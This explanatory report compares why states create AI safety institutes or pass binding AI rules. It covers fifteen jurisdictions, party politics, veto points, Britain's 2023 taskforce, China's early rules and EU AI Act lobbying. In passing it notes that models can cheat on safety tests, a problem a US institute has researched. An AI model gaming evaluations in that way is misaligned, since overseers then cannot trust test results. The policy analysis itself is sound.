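# Why some states adopt binding AI safety rules or create AI safety institutes

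## What AI safety institutes and binding AI rules are, and which states have them

Since 2023, governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence have mostly responded by creating an AI safety institute or adopting binding rules. An AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff test powerful AI models and study what could go wrong with them. A binding rule is a legal duty that AI companies or users have to obey. A few governments have adopted both, and many have adopted neither. Britain opened an institute in 2023 but three years later still has no law for frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Vietnam has a general AI law but no institute.

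Researchers have described states' decisions to adopt binding AI safety rules or create AI safety institutes far more often than they have explained them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early institutes in detail but explicitly sets aside why they appeared. Explaining these decisions first requires establishing exactly what governments adopted and when.

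### What an institute does

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly mandated body with technical staff that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name, since these names keep changing. The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name follows a September 2026 order, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

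AI safety institutes mainly test models. A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Staff give the model tasks in areas where its help would be dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological or chemical weapon, and record how far it gets. CAISSI, which is housed in NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency, does this under voluntary agreements with companies, according to NIST's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. It doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai that it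 has also assessed.

Besides testing models, the institutes do research and give advice. Much of the research is about measurement, since a test is worth little if a model can cheat on it, a problem CAISSI has published on. The institutes advise companies through guidelines and draft standards, and they also advise ministers. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter it had sent him about growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

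AI safety institutes usually cannot compel anyone to do anything. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the British institute, AISI, will see a model before release or hear about incidents. They added that it also does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

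Institutes also differ greatly in size and in how well they function, which a table showing only whether a state has one would hide. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. In November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government had meanwhile promised AISI another £120 million.

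### What a binding rule is

A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers or users that a public authority can enforce, unlike guidance or a voluntary pledge. The best-known examples are in the European Union's AI Act. It bans employers and schools from using AI to recognise the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Authorities can fine an employer that uses software to detect boredom in the faces of call-centre workers up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, without proof that any worker was harmed. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official guide to the law, lists this ban among nine. Eight took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

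Voluntary and binding arrangements can involve nearly the same test but differ in whether a company may legally refuse it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a voluntary US framework and a proposed binding one. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a company can decline to take part. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before release, for a 30-day review that the agency could extend by another 30 days.

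Most AI laws also cover much more than the dangers that institutes test for, and a state can have many binding AI rules without any on models that help to build weapons. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compared laws across eight jurisdictions and found that the key requirements typically concern transparency, accountability and fairness. The narrower laws commonly target hiring software, self-driving vehicles and generative AI.

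A state that has the power to enforce its AI rules may not yet be using it. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. That October, an Amazon Web Services policy official praised the country for treating the first year as a time for guidance more than for enforcement, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. Amazon sells AI services in Korea, so it has a stake in how the law is enforced. The law may also change. Korean legislators introduced nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One of them would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security.

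### Fifteen jurisdictions in late 2026

The table covers fourteen countries and the EU. It counts an institute from the date the government formally decided to create it and a rule from the date of its final passage. A rule counts only if it is part of a law or regulation written for AI. For the United States, the table counts only federal rules, although some U.S. states have their own AI laws. A dagger (†) marks an entry that observers dispute or could reasonably score differently.

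Several entries draw on surveys of many countries: the University of Zurich AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, and CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank comparison from September 2024. The American entry also uses *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which reviews events in Congress.

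| Group | Jurisdiction | Institute | Binding rule | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | European Union † | AI Office, 2024 | AI Act, in force since August 2024, duties phased in | October 2026, European Commission |
| Both | France † | AI Evaluation Center, 2024; national institute INESIA, 2025 | EU AI Act applies | Institute: 2025, partly CFG. Rule: October 2026, European Commission |
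| Both | South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | AI Basic Act, final January 2025, in force January 2026 | Institute: 2024. Rule: October 2026, 심 |
| Institute only | United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, 2023 | No law for frontier AI | November 2026, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| Institute only | United States † | CAISSI, 2023 | Federal frontier AI bills pending | December 2026, Lau and colleagues |
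| Institute only | Japan † | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025, mostly encourages cooperation | 2025, Simpson |
| Institute only | Canada | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | None; main bill lapsed in January 2025 | Institute: October 2024, Araujo and colleagues. Rule: January 2025 |
| Institute only | Singapore † | Digital Trust Centre, with this role since May 2024 | No comprehensive AI law | Institute: October 2024, Araujo and colleagues. Rule: 2026, Hilliard and colleagues |
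| Institute only | Australia † | Part of the national plan of December 2025 | Government decided against an AI-specific law | March 2026, AI Policy Observatory |
| Institute only | India † | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | No AI law; labelling duties within general internet rules | February 2026 |
| Rules only | China † | Safety network with weak government links | Labelling rules for AI-generated content, 2025, and earlier AI regulations | Institute: October 2024, Araujo and colleagues. Rule: 2025, Simpson |
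| Rules only | Vietnam | None known | AI law, passed December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Neither | Brazil | None known | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024, lower house still to vote | June 2025, AI Policy Observatory |
| Neither | Kenya | None known | National strategy only | 2025 |
| Neither | Switzerland | None known | Government promised a draft law by the end of 2026 | February 2025 |

Only the British and American rows draw on both official pages and news from autumn 2026. The entries for India, Vietnam, Kenya and Switzerland, which have no named source, are the least certain, along with the dates given for the South Korean institute and the lapse of Canada's bill. Brazil could easily have left the last group since, as that would take a vote in the lower house and the president's signature.

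Britain and the United States both considered new AI rules in the autumn, but neither changed group. The British government said in October that it would explore using an existing cyber security bill to strengthen legal protections, including ways to report serious AI incidents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The announcement did not itself change the law. In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues describe members of both parties working on AI bills, but none of the frontier bills had become law by 1 December.

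### Why the two outcomes need separate explanations

In this kind of research, the *outcome* is whatever a study tries to explain. The table gives little support for treating institutes and binding rules as two signs of a single outcome, such as "takes AI safety seriously". Of the fifteen jurisdictions, ten have an institute and five have binding rules. Three of the ten with an institute have rules (30 per cent), as do two of the five without one (40 per cent). The difference between those percentages means nothing with so few cases, but a strong link between the two outcomes would still be easy to see, and the table shows none.

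Excluding the eight disputed entries (marked with daggers) still leaves seven jurisdictions that cover all four groups. South Korea has both an institute and binding rules, Britain and Canada have only an institute, Vietnam has only binding rules, and Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland have neither.

There are good reasons to expect some states to have only an institute or only binding rules. A government can often create an institute on its own authority and with a modest budget. The American one dates from 2023 and still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A legislature normally has to pass an AI law. Brazil's bill needs the approval of two chambers and the president, and after January any federal American bill will need a Democratic Congress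 and a Republican president to agree, or a majority large enough to override a veto. Companies also have more reason to fight a rule than an institute, because they bear most of the cost of complying with a rule, while taxpayers fund an institute.

An institute can suit a government that dislikes binding rules. One of the tasks NIST gives CAISI is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A study that counted both Britain and Vietnam as "adopters" would be looking for one cause of two quite different decisions.

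### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A *condition* is a feature of a state or its situation that may help produce the outcome, such as a large AI industry or a recent change of government. A *necessary condition* is one without which the outcome does not occur. A *sufficient condition* is one that is always followed by the outcome, and it may combine several features.

A desk lamp that can run on mains current or a battery shows the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A working bulb is necessary for the lamp to light, but it is not sufficient, since the lamp stays dark while the switch is off. A working bulb, a switch that is on and mains current are sufficient together, as is the same combination with a charged battery in place of mains current. Mains current is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient by itself, but on many evenings it is part of the reason the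 lamp is on.

Governments often adopt similar policies for different reasons. One country might pass a law because of alarm over an incident, while another copies its neighbour's law without having had an incident. AI laws would then have no single cause.

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient. Britain shows that an institute is not sufficient for binding rules, at least not within three years, and Vietnam shows that it is not necessary. These counterexamples hold only if both states are classified correctly, though, and more than half of the entries in the table carry a dagger.

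### Why counting fifteen cases cannot settle it

With only about fifteen cases, counting which conditions go together with adoption reveals little, because the conditions can combine in so many ways. If each of the four main explanations (domestic politics, economic interests, foreign influence, and incidents with public alarm) came down to one yes-or-no condition, the four could combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, one more than there are cases. In practice, each explanation needs more than one condition. Domestic politics alone might include the party in power, the number of chambers that must agree and the skills of the civil service. Eight conditions can combine in 256 ways, so fifteen jurisdictions would leave at least 241 combinations without an example.

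A second problem is that a condition can look necessary by coincidence. For example, a condition might have nothing to do with AI rules but hold in ten of the fifteen jurisdictions. There are 3,003 ways to choose five jurisdictions from the fifteen, and in 252 of them all five come from those ten. The condition therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of being present in all five rule-makers. A researcher who tests ten such conditions, each independent of the others, has about a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one that falsely looks necessary.

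In real cases, economic and political conditions also occur together. The United States has many of the leading AI developers, a president who prefers voluntary pledges and, from January, a divided government. Its lack of a federal law on frontier AI fits an economic explanation and a political one equally well, and counting cannot separate the two when both sets of conditions are present.

The fifteen cases in the table are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than fifteen separate cases would. France has binding rules because the EU has them, which makes those two rows close to a single decision. Araujo and colleagues judge that the process in Britain heavily influenced all three of the first institutes. Brazil's bill borrowed heavily from the EU's act, according to the AI Policy Observatory.

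Counting cases can still rule out claims that are too strong. The more promising evidence comes from the order of events within each case and from who pushed for a measure or blocked it. This evidence is useful where rival explanations predict different things.

If domestic politics is the main driver, adoption should follow changes in government, legislative majorities and administrative capacity, even when a country's industry and foreign relations stay the same. If economic interests matter most, states should adopt measures that help their own firms or cost them little, so states with leading AI developers should create institutes and avoid binding rules. If foreign influence matters most, adoption should cluster after international meetings or after a powerful neighbour passes a law, even in countries where few people had asked for it, and states should copy designs and wording from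 abroad. If incidents and public alarm matter most, governments of different parties and with different industries should act soon after a shocking event, starting with those whose publics noticed it most.

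## The case for domestic politics: parties, institutions and state capacity

In the domestic explanation, adoption depends on who governs, how many actors can block a law, what the civil service can do, and whether a well-placed person pushes for it. Its main attraction is that it explains why states often have an institute or binding rules but not both. Governments can usually create an institute by executive decision alone, which fits the table above, where institutes are twice as common as binding rules.

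### Party control and veto points

Parties differ in how far they think the state should regulate business, so a change of government should change the odds of a binding rule. It should matter less for institutes, which cost companies little. This fits the record on institutes, which conservative governments founded in Britain and Japan, Democrats in the United States, and a liberal government in Canada. The party in power seems to affect what an institute works on more than whether it exists. There is less evidence on laws, because so few national parties have passed one. Researchers who want to measure party effects have turned to American state legislatures, as in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*.

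A *veto point* is an actor or body whose consent a law needs. An American federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature (or enough votes in Congress to override a veto). A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the laws it wants, because the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as the number of these actors grows and their preferences diverge. His argument implies that countries with many veto points will pass fewer AI laws but create roughly as many AI safety institutes as other countries.

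Counting veto points alone does not explain why the European Union passed its AI Act. The law needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and took 40 months from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes one of the compromises. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Negotiators reportedly chose that threshold as a middle ground between the Parliament and the European Commission, one of which wanted 10²⁴ and the other 10²⁶. The veto points slowed the law and changed its content but did not stop it, probably because all the main actors wanted some law.

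Britain, by contrast, shows that having few veto points makes a law possible but does not make it likely. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had a majority in 2023 and chose not to legislate. Labour then won a landslide in 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts, but Britain still has no such law.

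### The US federal government from Biden to Trump

President Biden, a Democrat, acted on AI without Congress. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that, by Chun and colleagues' count, gave more than 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies and relied largely on existing laws and agencies. His administration created the US AI Safety Institute at about the same time. When Britain launched its institute on 2 November, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

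The American institute's work also depended on the president's authority or companies' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. In October Biden directed it in a national-security memorandum to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. Donald Trump's election the next month put all of this in doubt. TIME reported that many Republicans were hostile to the institute as a possible obstacle to growth, although many in the party's rank and file supported AI regulation focused on national security.

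Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but he didn't close the institute. In June his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its direction. NIST, its parent agency, told scientists who partner with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. The United States also stayed out of the second and third joint tests that the international network of institutes ran. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer critical of these changes, writes that the centre now works only on security risks. That may be slightly too strong, since the centre has also published research on models that cheat in tests.

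By December 2026, the institute had been renamed twice and still had no statute of its own, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The administration relied on voluntary arrangements, including the accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September.

Veto points explain only part of this. In 2023 and 2024 Republicans held the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, so a law on Biden's terms had little chance. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held both chambers and the White House. They lacked 60 votes in the Senate, but the president preferred voluntary arrangements, and his White House tried to curb state AI laws, as Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* notes. The governing party's preferences seem to explain those two years better than veto points do. Veto points will matter more from January 2027, when a Democratic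 Congress faces a Republican president.

The institute's survival is harder to explain by party alone. The president had revoked the order behind his predecessor's AI policy, and he could also have closed a small centre that many in his party disliked. He probably kept it partly because a testing body is useful to governments with quite different aims, including one that mainly wants to assess Chinese models and protect American firms from foreign regulation. Because the institute had no statute, he could easily keep the staff and change its purpose.

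### Technical and administrative capacity

A government also needs skilled staff. An institute requires researchers who can test a frontier model, and a law requires officials who can draft duties, inspect companies and defend decisions in court.

States can lack different kinds of capacity. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a study of cybersecurity and digital governance in poorer countries, reports that scholars have begun to distinguish gaps in infrastructure, technical talent, participation in global forums and the ability to turn international norms into domestic enforcement. It also notes that sub-Saharan Africa scores low on an index of government readiness for AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes part of that gap not to a lack of national strategies but to weak infrastructure and data governance, which make strategies hard to carry out. Kenya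 fits this description, as it has a strategy but no AI safety institute or binding AI safety rule.

If state capacity matters, poorer states should rarely have institutes, because the researchers they would need can earn far more at AI companies. Weak capacity may not prevent a state from passing a law, since governments can borrow legal text from abroad fairly easily, but it should limit enforcement. Vietnam, which has a law but no known institute, is at least consistent with this.

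State capacity is not enough to produce a law, however. Britain probably had regulators that could have enforced AI rules, but it gave them no new rules to enforce. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes the high international reputation of Britain's data protection and competition regulators. It criticises the government's March 2023 AI white paper because ministers were unwilling to give regulators new statutory powers.

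A state also does not need much technical capacity when it decides to act. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the British institute, its parent department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Hogarth's second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years by the autumn.

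Years of experience are a crude measure, and Hogarth was describing his own success. Even so, Britain started with one researcher, so it clearly didn't need an expert civil service first. It had money and specialists nearby, and the taskforce hired from Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Few governments could recruit the same people in eleven weeks. For AI safety institutes, the state capacity that matters may therefore be the ability to hire experts quickly, which is harder to measure than existing expertise.

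### How Britain founded its institute

Political scientists use the term *policy entrepreneurs* for people who invest time, contacts and reputation in getting one policy adopted. They should have more success with institutes than with laws, because an adviser may need to convince only the prime minister to set up an institute. Britain in 2023 is the best-documented example.

The British institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023, and on 24 April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave it an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* put economic growth ahead of safety. The taskforce would invest in infrastructure and public-service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services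 within six months. The plan included safety largely because the public and businesses would be more willing to adopt systems they trusted.

The government modelled the taskforce on its Covid-19 vaccine taskforce and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped design it. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, according to TIME's profile, and saw himself as someone who could connect them with the government.

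In May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. After discussing what AI could do for the economy, he surprised them by turning to the risks. He then got each of them to agree to let British officials test their companies' models before release, TIME reported, citing people with knowledge of the meeting.

Sunak announced the agreement in a speech on 12 June and presented the £100 million as money for safety research. The next day the New Statesman reported the change of emphasis and pointed out that the government had proposed no new regulation. On 18 June the government named Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he received the same "delegated authority" as the vaccine taskforce so that he could make decisions quickly. He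 also agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. In eight weeks the prime minister had turned a growth programme into a safety programme with the same money and without a new law.

The agreement with the companies turned out to be vague. British negotiators asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government dropped the request when it realized that its testers could do what they wanted through a chat interface. TIME reported that officials concluded it was more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them. Executive power was enough to create the taskforce but gave it no legal authority over the companies.

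The taskforce also stayed close to the prime minister. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had led Sunak's domestic private office, and Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The Frontier AI Taskforce pointed out that its spending still went through the usual Treasury controls, and ministers answered to Parliament for it. The link with Downing Street has lasted. According to AISI, Henry de Zoete, a later director of the institute, was formerly the prime minister's AI adviser.

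On 26 October the UK government said it would establish an AI safety institute but was in no rush to regulate (Davies, *UK will tackle ‘dangers and fears’ of AI*, 2023). In a speech that day, Sunak asked how he could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* noted that firms across the sector had been asking for clarity and oversight. Their requests make his refusal to rush regulation harder to explain as a simple concession to business, although the firms that wanted clarity may not have been the ones that would have faced new duties.

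The institute opened on 2 November. Donelan had set out its design in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament without needing a vote. *Established AI Safety Institute*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database, accordingly lists the founding as an act of the executive branch. AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers after about a year of building the institute.

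The UK institute then remained in place after the prime minister who founded it was defeated. Labour kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025, through a written statement to Parliament. The minister said that the new name better reflected the staff's longstanding priorities, and that their work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias. But the launch announcement of November 2023 had listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore, so the new government had apparently narrowed the remit as well as changing the name, much as the Trump administration did a few months later. Clifford also stayed on after the change of party and led work on Labour's plan for AI and economic growth.

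The AI Now Institute's essay is more critical of this style of government. It describes the turn to AI safety in 2023 as the fourth phase of British AI policy under the Conservative-led governments from 2010. It argues that weak central coordination left technology strategy "reliant on ministerial whim". If that is right, Sunak's personal interest mattered so much partly because the institutions around him were weak, and it might have achieved less in a state with steadier long-term planning.

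### Regime type and China's early rules

Regime type, here mainly whether voters can remove a government in competitive elections, could affect the timing of AI rules in either direction. Democratic governments might regulate sooner because they answer to voters who may worry about AI. Autocratic governments might be quicker because they face fewer actors who can block a rule and have stronger reasons to control information. They should also have less use for an institute that depends on companies' consent, because they can order companies to cooperate.

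China's record favours the second prediction. Chun and colleagues report that its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on generative AI in August 2023. Several ministries jointly issued rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than a year and a half later.

Specialists explain China's AI rules partly by its leaders' aims. McIlvaney (2025) argues in *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* that the state has long limited access to information technology to maintain social order, and that AI could disrupt that order both online and offline. Chun and colleagues likewise note that China has focused on aligning AI with "core socialist values". These motives fit the content of the early rules, which mostly covered systems that choose what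 people see or that produce text, images and video. The leaders' desire to compete with the West as well as keep control also helps explain why China wrote separate rules for particular uses.

China's rule-making process is the other part of the explanation. It is less centralised than it looks from outside. Mid-level bureaucrats, academics, companies and think tanks help shape the details over several rounds, according to Chun and colleagues, who draw on the work of the China specialist Matt Sheehan. But these groups only advise, and no elected opposition has to consent. Ministries can also issue binding rules themselves. A general AI law was moving more slowly, and its prospects were still uncertain when Chun and colleagues wrote in 2024.

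Elections may matter less than what the executive can do alone. British and American governments usually need the legislature to put new duties on AI developers, whereas Chinese ministries can impose them directly. Industry size distinguishes the cases less clearly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that the United States and China both have large research and commercial sectors but organise regulatory authority differently.

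Vietnam, the other jurisdiction in the table with rules but no institute, is also a one-party state. If the five rule-makers were drawn at random from the fifteen jurisdictions, both one-party states would be among them just under 10 per cent of the time (10 of 105 possible pairings). That is suggestive, but two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and China's entry is marked with a dagger.

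Larger comparisons have not found a clear effect of regime type, though none measures quite the right thing. McIlvaney compared the number of AI policies in 69 countries with an index of electoral democracy and found no statistically significant relationship. More democratic countries had somewhat fewer "guidance and regulation" policies, but he treats this finding as purely exploratory. His study is an undergraduate thesis, and it counts a voluntary guideline the same as an enforceable law.

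The political scientist Filgueiras used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions behind an outcome, and found that authoritarian countries did better at developing AI. He measured AI development rather than the adoption of rules, so his result doesn't conflict with China's early regulation, since a government can promote an industry while controlling what it produces.

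### Whether personalities explain which states act

Much of the British account depends on Sunak, Clifford and Hogarth. The main objection to the domestic view is that people like them explain the timing of a state's action better than they explain which states act. If Sunak had lost office in the spring of 2023, Britain might have founded its institute later or given it a different brief. But Rachovitsa counts seven more institutes in the two years after Britain's, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. It is hard to believe that all eight countries happened to find an unusually determined leader within about two years.

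Hindsight makes the problem worse because almost any successful policy has someone who can plausibly claim credit for it. The fullest account of Clifford's role comes from a profile of him. Researchers seldom look for the people who pushed for an institute in Brazil or Switzerland and failed.

Hogarth's career shows how much depends on circumstances. In 2018, as the AI Now Institute recounts, he wrote an essay that described AI as a strategic national resource and asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google. The government did not, but five years later he was in charge of a £100 million taskforce. He had been interested in the subject throughout, but by 2023 ChatGPT had been released and the prime minister wanted to act.

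Defenders of the domestic view can reasonably reply that timing matters a great deal if later institutes copy the first one, and that individuals can decide what a body does even when they don't decide whether it exists. Without Sunak's intervention, the £100 million might well have gone mostly to infrastructure and public-service pilots. The view also rests on lasting differences between states in veto points and limits on executive power, which help to explain both China's speed and the failure of the United States to pass a law under Biden.

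This reply is stronger for laws than for institutes. Almost any government can set up a small technical body by executive decision, so the ease of doing so can't explain why Brazil and Switzerland have none. Weak capacity may explain Kenya's case, but probably not that of Switzerland, a rich country with excellent technical universities. A domestic explanation could still be that nobody with enough influence pushed for a Swiss institute, but until researchers look for people who tried to create one, this adds little to the fact that Switzerland has none.

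## The case for economic interests: industry, market size and competition

The strongest form of the economic explanation is that governments regulate AI when the cost falls on other countries' firms, and hold back when it falls on firms they hope to grow. This explanation does not require ministers to be corrupt or to ignore the risks. A country with a promising AI developer expects jobs, tax revenue and less dependence on American suppliers. Unlike the people who expect those gains, the people a rule would protect usually do not know that they would benefit.

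The explanation also fits cases where states create institutes but do not pass binding rules, since companies do not pay for an institute. A developer can also use a good result in a government test to reassure its customers. Like other explanations, this one leaves unclear why Switzerland, which has AI research and industry, has no institute.

### Four economic mechanisms

Lobbying by domestic developers is the most familiar mechanism. A costly safety rule gives a few companies a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each member of the public has only a little to gain from it. The economist Mancur Olson made this imbalance famous in the 1960s. If lobbying explains a decision, researchers should find that companies contacted the government before it changed its position, and that the new position resembles theirs.

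A government may also hold back without any lobbying, because it fears that investment will move abroad or that a rival country will win a technological race. Japan's government made this fear part of the case for its 2025 AI law. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, ranked Japan twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States. The law mostly encourages cooperation, which is consistent with this fear. But the outline also cited a survey in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation.

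A large market works in the other direction, because it gives a government bargaining power over foreign sellers. Suppose that complying with a new law costs a developer €50 million a year. The developer will comply in a market that brings in €1 billion, and will probably leave one that brings in €20 million. The European Union, with about 450 million people, can impose terms on American companies that a small country could not. (Other states may then copy the EU's law, which is part of the case for foreign influence.) South Korea's market also seems large enough. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, told American companies to expect new compliance requirements there.

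Companies sometimes ask for binding rules because they want legal certainty. A start-up that sells hiring software may lose a bank as a customer if neither knows what records a future law will require. Complying with one clear law can also cost less than years of guessing, or than following separate rules from several ministries. In such cases, a domestic industry favours binding rules, though it will usually want light ones.

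So two of these mechanisms tend to hold rules back and two tend to encourage them. That makes the explanation flexible, perhaps too flexible.

### What companies told the European Commission

Some of the best evidence on what companies want comes from a public consultation that the European Commission ran in 2020 and closed ten months before it proposed the AI Act. It received 1,216 contributions. Political scientists later analysed 505 of them, after excluding 460 from unidentified respondents, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505, or about 40 per cent.

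The questionnaire asked respondents to rate each item from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination or danger to safety, into a score for concern. They averaged six more about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for how strict the rules should be. They then used linear regressions to predict scores for each type of organisation.

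| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules. But the gap between businesses and NGOs on strictness is only about half a point, and the businesses' score of 4.18 is above "important". The typical business respondent wanted mandatory requirements of some kind. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

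The researchers also compared countries using a 0-to-10 index of the commercial AI sector, which includes measures such as start-up funding. The predicted strictness score for a business was about 4.4 in a country at the bottom of the index and about 4.1 in one at the top. This is consistent with the economic explanation, but the difference is modest, and even businesses in the countries with the strongest commercial AI sectors favoured mandatory requirements.

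These figures measure what organisations told the Commission they wanted rather than what governments adopted, and they predate ChatGPT. Companies that call human oversight important in a questionnaire may be less willing to accept a specific duty backed by a fine. When the European Parliament adopted its detailed position on the AI Act in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

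### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. A system that ranks job applicants would face strict duties whatever model it ran on. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of foundation models, and in autumn 2023 it was negotiating these with the member states' governments in the Council.

The talks broke down on 9 November at a technical meeting in the Council. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), some governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The firm described the position of France, Germany and Italy as a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies.

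The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which the press obtained later that month. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would also have to publish a "model card" describing each model (ITPro, *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*). The governments argued that the risks lie in particular uses of AI, not in the technology. In practice, the ChatGPT app would fall under the stricter rules but GPT-4, the model behind it, would not (Fortune, 2023).

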